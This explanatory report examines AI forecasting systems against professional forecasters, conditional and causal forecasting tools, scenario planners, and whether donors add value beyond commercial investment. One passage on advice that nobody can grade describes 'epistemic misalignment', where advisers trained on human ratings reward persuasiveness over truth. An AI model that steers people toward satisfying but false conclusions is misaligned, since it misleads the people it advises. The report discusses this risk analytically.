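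In its reply, Good Judgment cited Metaculus as evidence that professionals still led by a large margin. The results available at the time supported this, but the spring figures, published in September, showed that the gap had nearly closed.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported a p-value of 0.935 for the summer difference, which implies the interval in the table. Metaculus therefore can't rule out a modest lead for either side, such as the bots forecasting 56% or 64% where the professionals forecast 60%, but it can rule out a gap like the one in 2025. The change from spring to summer was too small to count as an improvement.

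Under this scoring rule, one very bad forecast can erase a season's lead. If the bots assign 0.1% to an event, the professionals assign 5% and the event happens, the bots lose 391 points on that question. They would need to lead by an average of about four points on the other 98 questions to make that up. If they never went below 2%, they would lose only 92 points, which explains why most winning bots set a minimum probability.

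In spring the professionals did better than the bots on 64% of the questions. This kind of lead can be hard to see from average scores, because the bots tended to win by more when they won. The bots did better on numerical questions and worse on the rest, but there were too few questions of each type to conclude much from this.

In summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. So a customer who could hire the best human forecaster might still get slightly better answers than from any single AI system, though with so many competitors, some of the ranking will be luck.

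Combining more bots doesn't necessarily produce better forecasts. All 274 of the summer bots together scored −12.08, far worse than the best ten, presumably because the weak bots made the combined forecast less accurate.

### The Metaculus Cup

Humans and bots compete in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament with about fifty questions a season. In spring 2026, humans came first and second, and Preseen's bot came third. Forecasters on Metaculus then gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer cup.

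*Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20 a bot called laertes was leading a forecasting cup with 661 points, while the best human had 621. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best humans, but now thought it was close. When the cup ended, two AI systems had finished ahead of all 600-plus human forecasters for the first time. One of them was Mantic's, according to a post by Mantic and Thinking Machines Lab that cites *The Economist*.

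Luck can strongly affect a ranking based on only fifty questions. Partway through the summer, only two of the ten best humans from spring were in the top ten again. Many human competitors also answer only a few questions, so outranking them is less impressive than their number suggests. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a basic Metaculus bot that ranked 33rd against 1,130 humans in the spring cup, and also 33rd against only the 54 most active. Still, the summer result agrees with the better-designed comparison against professionals.

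### How far the parity goes

Whether AI forecasters will now pull ahead is an open question. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted that AI wouldn't do much better than trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, because these depend so much on chance. Alexander thinks this is a good test of their wider view that AI will have trouble going far beyond humans in many fields. In July he expected the answer to become fairly clear within a year. A tie with the professionals at this point is consistent with Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction, but also with AI systems passing the human level as they continue to improve.

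Nearly all of this evidence comes from precisely worded questions that were resolved within months. For example, the spring questions on Metaculus resolved between January and May 2026, and included how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Nobody has comparable scores for ten-year forecasts or for questions about situations with little precedent.

Alexander ran into this limit when he asked how likely the US and China were to agree a treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system put the chance at 1% and Preseen's put it at 2.2%. People in Alexander's movement were putting a lot of money and effort into such a treaty, and the forecasts didn't change his mind about it. He suspected the question was too unlike those the systems had proved themselves on, but admitted that it looked bad to reject their advice the first time it was unwelcome. The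 systems' record on short-term questions can't show whether he or the systems are right.

The tests show that AI systems forecast about as well as a team of professionals on short-run, well-defined questions. A company that wants to know whether a regulator will approve a merger by June, for example, can now get a forecast of that quality for a few dollars. If a busy prediction market already has a price for the same question, that price is worth checking first.

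## Tools for scenarios, what-if questions and strategic advice

A health ministry can now get a good forecast of how many people will have caught bird flu by the end of March. But to decide whether to close the live-bird markets, it needs to know how many people would catch it with the markets open and with them closed. The ministry also has to think of its options and judge how much lost income for traders is worth accepting to prevent an infection.

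Developers have built tools for some of this work and only described tools for the rest:

| Tool | What it does | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional forecaster | Forecasts one event supposing that another happens | On sale |
| Decision forecaster | Forecasts the result of each option in a choice | On sale |
| Model builder | Writes out a calculation that users can inspect and change | Working tools |
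| Question decomposer | Turns a vague question into measurable ones | Part of some AI forecasters; a proposal as a separate tool |
| Scenario planner | Describes several possible futures and plans for them | Prototype |
| Automated wargame | Has AI systems play the people and governments in a scenario | Proposal |
| Horizon scanner | Watches the news for early signs of danger | People do it with software; full automation is a proposal |
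| Automated analyst | Explains the likely motives behind a public action or statement | Proposal |

### When an accurate forecast is bad advice

Alexander uses an election to show how a conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose someone asks in 2025 whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The correct answer may be yes even if the Democrats would do no harm. Tariffs and a war could damage the economy in 2026 and make the Republican president unpopular. The bad economy would help the Democrats win and continue into 2027.

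An invented example shows how large the error can be. In 50 of 100 equally likely futures, the economy is already weak before the 2026 election, and the Democrats win 80% of those. In the other 50, the economy is strong and they win 20%. Whoever wins, the chance of a bad economy in 2027 is 70% if it was weak in 2026 and 20% if it was strong.

| Economy before the election | Winner | Futures | Bad economy in 2027 |
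|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Democrats | 40 | 28 |
| Weak | Republicans | 10 | 7 |
| Strong | Democrats | 10 | 2 |
| Strong | Republicans | 40 | 8 |

Suppose the outcome of an election has no effect on the economy. Of 100 possible futures, the Democrats win in 50, and the economy is bad in 30 of those (60%). The Republicans win in the other 50, and the economy is bad in 15 of those (30%). An AI forecaster that gave these two percentages would be perfectly calibrated, but a voter who took them as advice would wrongly conclude that electing Democrats doubles the risk of a bad economy.

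The error disappears when the forecaster adds the earlier state of the economy as a variable. Among the futures with a weak economy, the risk is 70% whoever wins, and among those with a strong one it is 20%. To get a causal forecast for a Democratic win, the forecaster weights these two figures by how common weak and strong economies are before the election, not by how common they are among Democratic victories:

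P(bad economy | do(Democrats win)) = 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45%

Here "do" means bringing about the win without changing anything that came before it. The same calculation for the Republicans also gives 45%.

A real forecast would need many more variables, such as whether the country is at war. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations. Alexander thinks it would be crazy to ask human forecasters to cover them all, but that using an AI would only make the bill somewhat larger. At $8 each, the price of the forecast about colds, 1,024 forecasts would cost about $8,000, though a system could presumably reuse much of its research. At least one company already tries something like this, but there are no studies of how well it works.

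If the forecaster leaves out the war, some of the error remains, but adding more variables doesn't always help. If the winners raise taxes and this slows the economy, comparing only futures with the same taxes would hide harm the winners caused. So the forecaster needs a roughly correct picture of what causes what to choose the right variables, and no amount of computing guarantees that.

### Forecasting each option

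FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic sell conditional forecasts. FutureSearch's system forecasts the outcome with and without the condition in a single run, so that the two answers are consistent. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* gives the example of forecasting when the US will lift a restriction on an AI model. The date depends heavily on whether officials imposed the restriction by mistake or because of a real risk of foreign access. A conditional forecast suits this question because the user wants to know what the cause implies about the date and isn't choosing the cause.

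FutureSearch's *Decision* describes the company's separate tool for comparing choices. A funder might enter grants of $0, $300,000 and $2 million and get the probability that a lab publishes its study under each. The tool is supposed to estimate only the effect of the money, leaving out funders' tendency to choose labs that would have done well anyway. Users can also set assumptions, such as that no other funder will step in if this one refuses. If another would, the true effect of the grant might be close to zero.

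FutureSearch's *Dump the CEO, Thirty Years Later* lists conditions under which such a forecast is effectively causal. The user has to control the decision fully, supply the background, decide soon, and be unable to reverse the decision easily. Grant decisions meet these conditions quite well. A board's decision whether to fire its CEO doesn't, because a board that keeps the CEO today can still fire them next month, so the two futures may end up much the same.

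FutureSearch still tried to forecast how replacing a CEO would affect a company's earnings, because the economist Robin Hanson had proposed prediction markets for this question three decades earlier. It forecast earnings per share three years ahead at eight large companies, both if the board kept the CEO and if it replaced the CEO. A run took about twenty minutes and cost about $30. For Boeing, the median forecast was $7.13 if the CEO stayed and $5.93 if not. But even if the CEO stayed, the forecast gave a 10% chance of earnings below $0.57 and a 10% chance of earnings above $14.10. An adviser has to find a small difference between two very uncertain futures, which is much harder than describing either one.

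When FutureSearch repeated the run, the gap between keeping and replacing the CEO changed by no more than about thirty cents at seven of the eight companies. FutureSearch took this consistency as a reason to trust the tool. Advice that changed with every run would be useless, but a system with a mistaken theory of what CEOs do could make the same mistake every time.

Another of its checks is less encouraging. FutureSearch asked for ordinary forecasts of the same earnings, without mentioning any choice, and expected them to be close to the forecasts for keeping the CEO. Boeing's ordinary forecast was $5.93, the same as its forecast for replacing the CEO. At four of the eight companies, the ordinary forecast differed from the "keep" forecast by at least as much as the supposed effect of a new CEO. FutureSearch found the differences reassuringly small compared with the overall uncertainty. An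 error shared by both options would also cancel out of the gap between them. Still, a board shouldn't put much weight on an effect no larger than the change from asking the question differently.

How the options are described also matters. In earlier forecasts for several of the same companies, FutureSearch had found replacement CEOs who would add value. Those options named a successor who would start within weeks, whereas in the later ones the board would remove the CEO first and find a successor over the following months.

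FutureSearch's *Forecast a Decision* works through an example for Meta. The tool estimated that appointing Larry Culp, who runs GE Aerospace, as chief executive would raise Meta's share price by 3.4%, adding $51 billion to the company's value. The 10th to 90th percentile range was −20% to +27%, so the $51 billion figure alone would make the estimate seem far more precise than it was.

### Replaying a game with one change

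An AI system that matches professionals on ordinary questions may still be bad at conditional ones. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), the technical report on Bridgewater's system, covers only unconditional yes-or-no questions and says that adding conditional ones would likely take significant extra work.

Around late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. According to Alexander, the source for this result, the models seemed not to fully understand what conditional questions meant. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement rather than a sudden leap. They thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at such questions, but wouldn't guess how it compared with an average smart person. The institute is preparing a benchmark that should give a better answer within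 a few months.

Causal forecasts are harder to test because nobody can rerun history, so the institute's researchers use *Freeciv*, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, in which several peoples found cities, develop technology and fight. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), a forecaster gets a report on a game at turn 60 and answers questions about turns 90 to 270, such as whether the Komi will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. For a causal question, the researchers copy the saved game, make one change, such as switching one people's government to a republic or adding 500 gold to its treasury, and let the computer play on.

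When they knew about the change, all nine models in the main comparison made forecasts that were, on average, closer to what happened in the changed game than their original forecasts were. This shows only that using the information was better than ignoring it.

A further test with Claude Opus 4.5 is more worrying. The model's Brier score was 0.169 on the ordinary questions and 0.165 when the researchers added a condition that changed nothing. With the switch to a republic it was 0.360, much worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model was responding to the change itself and not just to the word "if", though it forecast the consequences badly.

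Forecasts for the game also underestimated the risk of disaster. For treasury size late in the game, about half of the outcomes fell below the forecasts' 10th percentile, when only a tenth should have. A finance minister relying on such forecasts would keep far too little in reserve.

These models date from late 2025 or earlier, and Lee and colleagues describe the causal tests as demonstrations. The human comparison is weaker still, since the ten volunteers did about as well as someone who gave every outcome the same probability. Luck also affects the results, because the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. The researchers suggest replaying each position many times with different random numbers, so they can compare a forecast of, say, 70% with how often the event happens.

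The computer players in *Freeciv* follow fixed rules, while a real government may change its strategy when a rival does. Alexander hopes the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting will be similar in the game and the real world, but nobody has shown this. Other kinds of tests are also appearing, such as *WhatIf-Bench* (October 2026), a benchmark for forecasting data series when somebody intervenes.

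### Models that users can inspect

A minister who doesn't trust a bare probability may prefer to see the calculation. Squiggle AI takes a problem in ordinary language and writes a short program that estimates the answer. For a bird flu outbreak, the program might multiply 5,000 infections by a 4% chance of needing hospital care to get 200 patients. If the ministry's doctors think 8% is more realistic, they can change that number and the estimate becomes 400.

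Coefficient Giving wanted more tools like this because they let other forecasters, and the people who use the forecasts, see a forecaster's reasoning. They could also help AI forecasters. But the doctors can correct only what is in the program, so if it leaves out nurses falling ill, changing the hospital rate won't fix the omission.

Other tools link many forecasts in a model. In 1966 Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer, at the research organisation RAND, drew up grids showing how each future event would change the probability of the others. Experts had to fill in the grids by hand, which took too long to keep up with events. Metaculus later built an app for mapping such connections, presented in *Introducing Radiant, a networked forecasting tool for strategic decision-makers*.

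FutureSearch's *The shared world model behind every forecast* describes an automated version, which the company now applies to its customers' forecasts. If separate forecasts give three rival candidates chances of winning that add up to 110%, at least one must be wrong, and the system adjusts them. In past-casting tests, this improved the Brier score by 0.0014 on average, and by about 0.005 on the questions where the system made a change. These gains are small, but the leading systems are now so close that gains of this size affect the rankings. Better predictions of events don't show that the system has found the right causes.

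### Asking the right questions

Coefficient Giving also wanted a tool that would turn vague questions, such as "What will be the overall effect of X?", into precise ones. It would look for intermediate steps, early signs and necessary conditions that forecasters could quantify. For the bird flu outbreak, these might include whether the virus spreads between ferrets in a laboratory, or whether a farm worker infects a relative. Breaking questions down this way matters most for global catastrophes, because people can check the steps long before a catastrophe would occur.

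Some forecasting systems, such as Cassi's, already break up questions. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), a February essay on tools for "strategic awareness", proposes a fuller version. A user could type "How good will UK AI be in two years?" as easily as a web search. The tool would choose several measurable versions, forecast each one, and explain how the answers might differ from what the user had in mind. It might also warn the user about questions in areas where its record is weak.

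AI forecasters can now supply the probabilities these tools need, so the harder part is choosing what to measure. A user who asks about Britain's progress in AI might mean the number of British AI start-ups or the scores of the best British model, which could easily move in opposite directions. A developer can't tell from any score which one the user meant.

### Scenarios and wargames

Scenario planning helps people prepare for several futures without deciding which is most likely. In *Deep Future*, Gordon Brander describes his prototype, which begins with a question such as what cancer research will look like in ten years. It lists the trends and people that could affect the answer, and picks out important forces whose direction is uncertain. Two such forces, each with two possible outcomes, give four scenarios. The planner then looks for strategies that would work in most of them, and for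 early signs of which one is coming.

Brander says the program can do an analysis in 15 minutes that would normally take several days. The results weren't as good as an experienced facilitator's, but users could apply the method to many more questions.

Forethought has proposed something more ambitious, a tool that would play a scenario out hundreds of times:

1. The user describes a situation and a possible action, and the tool helps to fill in the details.
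2. The tool identifies the most important people, organisations and outside forces.
3. AI models play the people and organisations, while another model, the "game master", decides what happens as a result of their choices.
4. The tool repeats the scenario many times and looks for patterns.
5. The user gets the likelihood of the main outcomes and the points where a small change could have made a big difference, and can ask what would happen under a different action.

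If a neighbouring country closes its border in 60 of 100 runs, 60% is how often this happens in the simulation, not the probability that it will happen in reality. If the game master portrays governments as more sensible than they are, it will do so in every run. Forethought warns that such a bias would affect everything that follows. It suggests testing the method by past-casting and comparing the near-term parts of scenarios with expert forecasts. Neither check can fully show whether a scenario for 2030 captures what is really going on or is just a coherent story. When it issued its call, Coefficient Giving was also unsure whether AI could run a coherent wargame in real time.

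RAND and Metaculus have worked on a method people can use to address part of this problem. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* outlines how to combine scenario planning with crowd forecasting. Planners can use scenarios to choose which events to ask forecasters about, then use the forecasts to judge which scenarios deserve attention.

In a comment on Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness*, a reader with experience of strategic foresight objected to automating scenarios at all, because much of the benefit comes from getting the right people into a room to think about the future. Many British civil servants are trained in these methods, and the reader feared that automation would make the training look like an unnecessary expense. Officials might also accept four options from a computer when someone in the room would have known of a fifth. An automated tool could avoid some of these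 problems by preparing material for a workshop instead of replacing it.

### Watching for early signs

Scenario planners need to notice when one of their scenarios starts to come true. Sentinel, a team of forecasters that watches for global catastrophes, relies on software to help sort through the news and on people to judge what matters. *Deep Future* includes a list of warning signs for each scenario. Brander expects AI agents to check such lists better than people do, because agents can read the news all day and send alerts immediately.

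Forethought's third proposal for strategic awareness is to automate open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information. Someone reading that a company blames a foreign government for a cyberattack could click on the claim and see other explanations, with the evidence and a probability for each. The tool would draw on a database of what the people and organisations involved had said, owned and done.

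Forethought thinks that listing three plausible explanations could improve on most news coverage. Working out which one is true is much harder and may be impossible from public information. Somebody is often hiding the evidence in the cases where people most need an answer, and organisations that expect this sort of analysis will be more careful about what they publish.

### Advice that nobody can grade

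Events eventually show whether a forecast was right, but other kinds of thinking have no such check, as Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden point out in *AI for AI for Epistemics*. For example, if an AI adviser tries to clear up a minister's confusion about what fairness between countries means, the minister may feel enlightened even if the explanation is wrong.

If developers train the model to get higher ratings from people, they could reward persuasiveness instead of truth, because people are poor judges of whether an explanation has clarified something or only satisfied them. Forethought uses the term epistemic misalignment for the danger that powerful tools will lead people's thinking away from the truth unnoticed. This can happen without the tool seeking power or trying to deceive anyone.

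*AI for AI for Epistemics* gives the extreme example of AI advisers helping people reason their way to the wrong conclusion about whether digital minds are conscious. People might then hand the future over to digital minds that aren't conscious, or mistreat ones that are. Using a second AI system to grade the first doesn't solve the problem, since somebody still has to know whether the second is right. Human experts could do the grading, but they would make up a growing share of the cost as AI takes over the rest of development.

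Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden think most tools can become fairly useful before this problem gets serious, because general models already make mostly sensible judgments. The problem becomes serious when developers try to make the tools excellent. The two admit they have no clear idea how to solve it.

They consider tools for conceptual research the most exposed. Strategic advisers are probably close behind, because they combine causal claims that nobody can check with judgments about what matters. So are some of the personal tools in Forethought's wider series of sketches, such as a coach that helps people understand themselves, since its users would mostly judge it by how helpful it felt. Scenario planners are exposed too, except where parts of their scenarios can be checked within a few months. Short-run forecasters are the safest, but forecasts for 2050 are exposed because their outcomes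 will come too late to train on.

Hidden bias is a related worry. A reader of Forethought's newsletter expected half of the public to think an AI adviser left-wing and the other half to think it right-wing, even if it was perfectly fair. The reader proposed building a separate model and publishing all of its training data. Outsiders could then look for slanted sources, but they couldn't tell from the data whether the model's advice on a new problem was good.

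Some advice can be tested with a randomized experiment. Suppose a funder has twenty proposals it considers equally good and enough money for ten. It could record an AI adviser's forecasts of what each project would achieve with and without a grant, then choose the ten by lottery. Two years later, the difference between the funded and unfunded projects would show whether the forecasts were right about the average effect of the money. With several hundred grants, the funder could also learn whether the forecasts had identified the projects that would benefit most. A government deciding whether to sign a treaty on AI has no comparison group, so it would have to judge the adviser's reasoning instead.

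## How much charity adds when companies are already paying

Companies already sell forecasts, and some also sell comparisons of options. If they will build the remaining tools anyway, donors could spend their money on something else.

### The objection

Accurate forecasts are worth a lot of money. Suppose a manufacturer will lose $10 million if a foreign government bans exports of a part it needs, and spare stock costing $1 million would prevent the loss. Buying the stock makes sense if the chance of a ban is above 10%. If the managers guess 5% and a good forecaster tells them 20%, the forecast saves them $1 million on average, which is the $2 million expected loss minus the $1 million cost of the stock. At $8 a forecast, the price Alexander paid for the one about colds, they could afford a forecast for every part they buy.

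Forecasts like this should attract customers, so investors should be willing to fund anyone who looks likely to supply them. A charity that funds a start-up's forecaster may therefore just be paying for work that investors would have funded. Even if they wouldn't have backed that company, a rival may release an equally good system a few months later, and general models such as ChatGPT and Claude will then catch up with both. A tool can therefore be very valuable even if the grant that paid for it achieved almost nothing. Donors should care about a grant's counterfactual impact, which is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it.

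### Private money

Mantic, whose system finished ahead of every human in the summer Metaculus Cup, raised its first $4 million in 2025 from investors including the trading firm DRW, according to Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025). Eclibra's *Mantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов. Что это значит для прогнозов на 10 лет* (2026) reports that Mantic announced another $25 million in September 2026 from backers including DRW, Microsoft's venture fund and Thinking Machines Lab. The second figure may be unreliable, because Eclibra, a Russian-language technology site, credits the article to an AI agent, and the headline wrongly calls all 676 of the humans Mantic beat superforecasters.

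Former Meta employees founded Sooth Labs to build models that forecast geopolitical and market events for businesses. In April 2026 it was raising about $50 million, which would value it at roughly $335 million, according to Bloomberg's *AI Pioneers Back Startup Building Models to Predict Events* (2026). Its backers include Yann LeCun, who used to lead AI research at Meta, and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist.

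Cassi started with far less, raising £500,000 (about $670,000) in its first funding round, according to Mishcon de Reya (2025), the law firm that advised it. Seven months later, Cassi's system became the first to rank above superforecasters on ForecastBench's market questions. A charity could have paid for a round of that size with one ordinary grant, since Coefficient Giving's call offered up to $1 million, but investors funded it first.

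If Eclibra's figure is right and Sooth raised what it wanted, these rounds come to about $80 million. Coefficient Giving had planned to spend $8–10 million on forecasting and sound reasoning together. The total leaves out FutureSearch and Preseen, which don't seem to have public figures, and whatever Bridgewater, xAI and Google DeepMind have spent on their own systems. Investors can be wrong about demand, and the total doesn't measure how much customers are paying. But the rounds do show that a developer with a promising forecaster can raise money without a charity's help.

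Some developers can also make money by trading on their own forecasts. FutureSearch told Alexander that its "market-neutral" portfolio, built to make money whether share prices in general rise or fall, was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believed this and the Preseen founder's story of turning $35 into $2 million. But he heard both stories at an industry conference, where founders whose systems lost money had less reason to speak up.

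Alexander recounted on Astral Codex Ten that he asked Preseen's founder whether another seven months would turn the $2 million into $200 billion. The founder said no, because the AI had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi and people with similar AIs were now competing for the rest. Trading profits therefore reward early entrants and then shrink, and they give traders a reason to keep their best forecasts secret. The public still gets some of the benefit, because each bet moves the market price towards the trader's forecast, but only on questions that have a market.

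### How long users would have waited

The advocates concede much of this. Forethought thinks donors can bring obviously profitable tools forward by only weeks or months, and Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden accept that investors probably already want forecasting tools. Hardly anyone now argues that accurate short-run forecasts require charity.

Forethought replies that markets take time. It argues that so much money and talent is going into AI because there are more good opportunities than people have taken up. Extra money should therefore bring almost any application forward a little. That is probably true, but a donor can't tell from this argument whether "a little" means a day or a year.

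The gap between general models and specialised forecasters gives a rough upper limit on how much sooner a grant could make accurate forecasts available. In July 2026 Alexander estimated that general models were 9 to 12 months behind, and in November he put the gap at about six months. If a charity had funded the only specialised forecaster in the world, the grant could have brought its accuracy forward by about six months at most, because a general model would have matched it by then. But there are several competing systems, so users who lost one could switch to the next best. They might lose a few weeks of progress, or nothing they would notice.

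These are loose estimates, and the drop from July to November may not mean that the gap is closing. But Alexander expects general models to match top human forecasters by the end of 2026. He thinks the big AI companies will probably copy the specialised start-ups, which have little to protect them from this. That would be bad for the start-ups' investors, but users would get the same forecasts from a chatbot they already have.

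The six-month limit applies only to accuracy on questions that many people want answered. If tools have no paying customers, start-ups might not build them and AI companies might not copy them, so the wait could be much longer. Forethought's larger estimates, of many months or even years, are for tools like these.

### What companies leave undone

A company has good reason to build a tool if the people who benefit will pay for it and competitors can't get most of the benefit for free. The tools that advocates want differ a lot in how well they meet these conditions.

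Financial forecasts meet both conditions, so donors have no reason to pay for more work on them. Bridgewater built its own forecaster, DRW invested in Mantic, and Preseen's bot beat all the humans in Market Pulse, a Metaculus tournament about finance.

#### Public forecasts on AI risk

Businesses will pay for forecasts of chip sales, but few would pay to tell the public how likely an AI system is to escape its developers' control. There is some demand inside AI companies. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of Mantic, used to work at Google DeepMind, and Eclibra reports that the idea for Mantic came from needing to estimate the chances of world events that mattered for AI development. But an AI company that buys such forecasts for its own planning needn't publish them.

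A donor could fill this gap by buying forecasts instead of building a forecaster. At $8 each, weekly forecasts on a hundred questions would cost about $42,000 a year. Effective altruists, who do much of the work on AI safety, could use the forecasts to decide on grants. Alexander thinks it is easy to persuade them to take forecasts seriously, but hard to persuade politicians.

Forecasters keep underestimating AI progress. In summer 2026, according to Alexander, the top humans and AI systems gave a 5% chance that by the end of the year AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. AI did solve one, and although a single miss at 5% wouldn't prove much, repeated misses in the same direction are harder to dismiss. Customers who ask about mergers and elections have little reason to pay for research into this weakness, so a donor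 who funded it would probably add something.

#### Conditional forecasts for policy

FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already sell conditional forecasts, so this gap is smaller than it was when Coefficient Giving asked for them. Companies can also add features quickly. Alexander's July article explained how a conditional forecast can be misleading as advice. When he sent FutureSearch a draft, the company responded by adding explicitly causal forecasts to its product, without needing a grant.

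Testing whether the feature works is much harder, because many of the conditions will never come true. If they have a 20% chance on average, a tester who wants 500 scored forecasts has to write about 2,500 questions and then wait. A company that paid for this test might find that its system was bad at conditional forecasts, which it would not want to advertise. If the system did well, customers might not believe a test the seller had designed.

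Businesses will pay for some conditional forecasts, such as how a price rise would affect sales. A forecast of how a new law would affect hospital deaths has a less obvious buyer. Patients would benefit most but won't buy it, and the health ministry may have no budget for it. The ministry could get this forecast from a general-purpose system for a few dollars, but it has no evidence that it should trust the answer.

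#### Open benchmarks

Independent tests could supply that evidence, but companies have little commercial reason to fund them. If one company pays for a public benchmark, its rivals can use it too, and people will suspect the company of choosing questions that suit its own system.

Private developers have entered their systems in ForecastBench, a test that somebody else runs. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute opened it to outside systems in October 2025 and let entrants use any tools they liked. xAI, Cassi, Lightning Rod and Mantic took part. Outside systems soon ranked second and third, behind the superforecasters but ahead of all the institute's own baseline models.

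The companies might have improved just as fast without ForecastBench, since they were also trying to please customers and win Metaculus tournaments. But the benchmark clearly added a public comparison with human experts, which buyers would have struggled to make themselves. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden suggest in *AI for AI for Epistemics* that organisations with good incentives but little money should concentrate on public evaluation. This could cost less than building the tools, and it would put pressure on richer developers to build them well.

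Another test of ordinary forecasting accuracy would add little because good ones already exist. Tests of conditional forecasts, explanations and advice are scarcer.

#### Models that know nothing after a certain date

Few customers want a model trained on nothing written since 2015, because it couldn't help with tasks that need recent information. Forecasting researchers would find it very useful, though, because they could ask it for ten-year forecasts and score them immediately.

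Even a small leak of later information can spoil a test on past events. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists a test on 177 Metaculus questions in which an AI system's Brier score was 0.0934 and the human crowd's was 0.0952. If the system had come across the answer to just one of those questions, and so forecast 100% instead of 43%, that would account for its whole lead. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on claims that AI beat superforecasters in tests like this, and recommends live tournaments instead. Live tournaments avoid leaks, but a ten-year forecast still takes ten years to score.

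Mantic has no obvious reason to share its archive of dated material with competitors, so each company may pay for a similar one. A donor could pay for one that everyone can use. Training a capable model from scratch would cost far more than a typical grant, and a donor would probably have to persuade an AI company to do it. The model would also have less text to learn from than current models, so a method that improved its forecasts might not improve theirs.

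#### Adoption by public bodies

Cassi is aiming its product at company boards and military commanders, so large defence ministries can expect sales calls. A small health agency may wait much longer, because passing its security checks could take as long as passing a defence ministry's, for a contract worth much less. A donor could pay for the work of passing those checks, or for somebody inside the agency to try several tools and tell colleagues which ones are good.

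A grant for this needs a narrow purpose. If it pays for licences that the agency would have bought next year, the donor is again paying for something that would have happened anyway.

### When AI does most of the development

The gaps will change as AI does more of the work of building tools. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden expect AI to do a growing share of product design, programming and even choosing what to try next. Anyone with enough computing power could then build a strong tool quickly. They also expect progress to depend increasingly on computing power, trust and ways to check quality.

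Developers will need computing power to run the AI systems doing the research, to carry out experiments, and perhaps to train specialised models. The best tools may therefore come from whoever has the most to spend, such as AI companies and governments. A charity with a few million dollars can't compete with them directly. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden think the charity should try to interest these companies and governments in the tools now, and help them develop good judgment about which ones to build.

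If a charity lobbied an AI company to spend money on advisory tools, it would be hard to know whether the lobbying had worked. If the company later spent $100 million on them, the charity would be tempted to take the credit, even if the company had acted for commercial reasons.

More computing power won't by itself make people trust a tool. For short-run forecasts, a good public track record should help a lot, and commercial developers have good reason to build one. Trust is harder to earn for tools that track misinformation. Building a good one currently takes editorial judgment and subject knowledge, which responsible organisations tend to have more of. If automation makes computing power the main requirement, a government that wants to spread propaganda can buy it as easily as a newspaper can. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden therefore want trustworthy trackers in use early. They also want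 outsiders to be able to inspect the tools, so that people who disagree about which to trust have a record to check.

Computing power will not solve the problem of grading advice either. Automated development could make it worse by producing tools that are very good at achieving the wrong goal. Part of the solution may be data that nobody has collected yet. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden suggest gathering people's judgments about what wise decisions look like, or recording researchers' internal discussions so that a later system can learn how the researchers work. Both take human time, and more AI labour may not speed them up much. They also suggest designing methods for AI systems to practise against each other, with good reason to expect the practice to lead towards the truth. Models might be able to learn a lot from such a method before they can invent it.

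All this makes ordinary software less attractive to a donor deciding today. Suppose an interface for a scenario planner costs $300,000 to build now and will cost $10,000 in two years. Paying the higher price makes sense only if using the planner during those two years is worth the extra $290,000, or if starting early has some lasting effect. Forethought itself recommends leaving some work until AI can do it cheaply. But some data has to be collected as events happen. If nobody records how a health ministry debates its options during an outbreak in 2027, AI won't be able to recover that discussion in 2029, however much computing power it has.

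A grant can still pay for useful tools that nobody has got round to building, and if AI is changing quickly, two years without such a tool may be a long time. But the grant will provide a shorter head start than it would have when software was expensive to build.

### Two grants compared

Suppose a donor has $500,000 to spend over a year, either on a grant to a company building a general forecaster or on a public benchmark of conditional forecasts. A rough calculation can compare how many days of progress each would buy.

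For the general forecaster, assume that companies spend the $80 million they have raised over two years, or $40 million a year. Assume also that progress is proportional to spending, and that the grant doesn't lead investors to put in any less. The grant then brings forward a year's worth of progress by

days saved = 365 × g / (M + g)

where g is the grant and M is what companies would spend in a year anyway. With g = $0.5 million and M = $40 million, the answer is 4.5 days. Even this is probably too high, because M leaves out the big AI companies and because adding 1% to a budget rarely adds 1% to the speed.

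For the benchmark, the calculation is

expected days saved = p × q × d

where p is the chance that no other benchmark will do the same job, q is the chance that developers will use the new one to improve their systems, and d is the number of days by which this brings better conditional forecasts forward. The Forecasting Research Institute is already preparing a benchmark of conditional forecasts, so p might be only 50%. The companies that entered ForecastBench are a reason for some optimism about q, so call that 50% as well. If d is three months, or 91 days, the expected gain is 23 days. Of these numbers, d has the least evidence behind it.

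Here is what happens when one assumption changes at a time:

| Assumption | General forecaster | Conditional benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 4.5 days | 23 days |
| Companies spend $80 million a year | 2.3 days | 23 days |
| The benchmark brings progress forward by two weeks, not three months | 4.5 days | 3.5 days |
| There is a 90% chance that another benchmark does the same job | 4.5 days | 4.6 days |
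| Companies spend only $2 million a year | 73 days | 23 days |

A day of earlier progress on general forecasts may not be worth the same as a day on conditional ones. Under the original assumptions, the general forecaster would be the better choice only if each day of progress on general forecasts were worth more than five times as much as a day on conditional ones. That seems unlikely for a donor who wants to help ministers compare policies, but a donor who expects ministers to ignore conditional forecasts might disagree.

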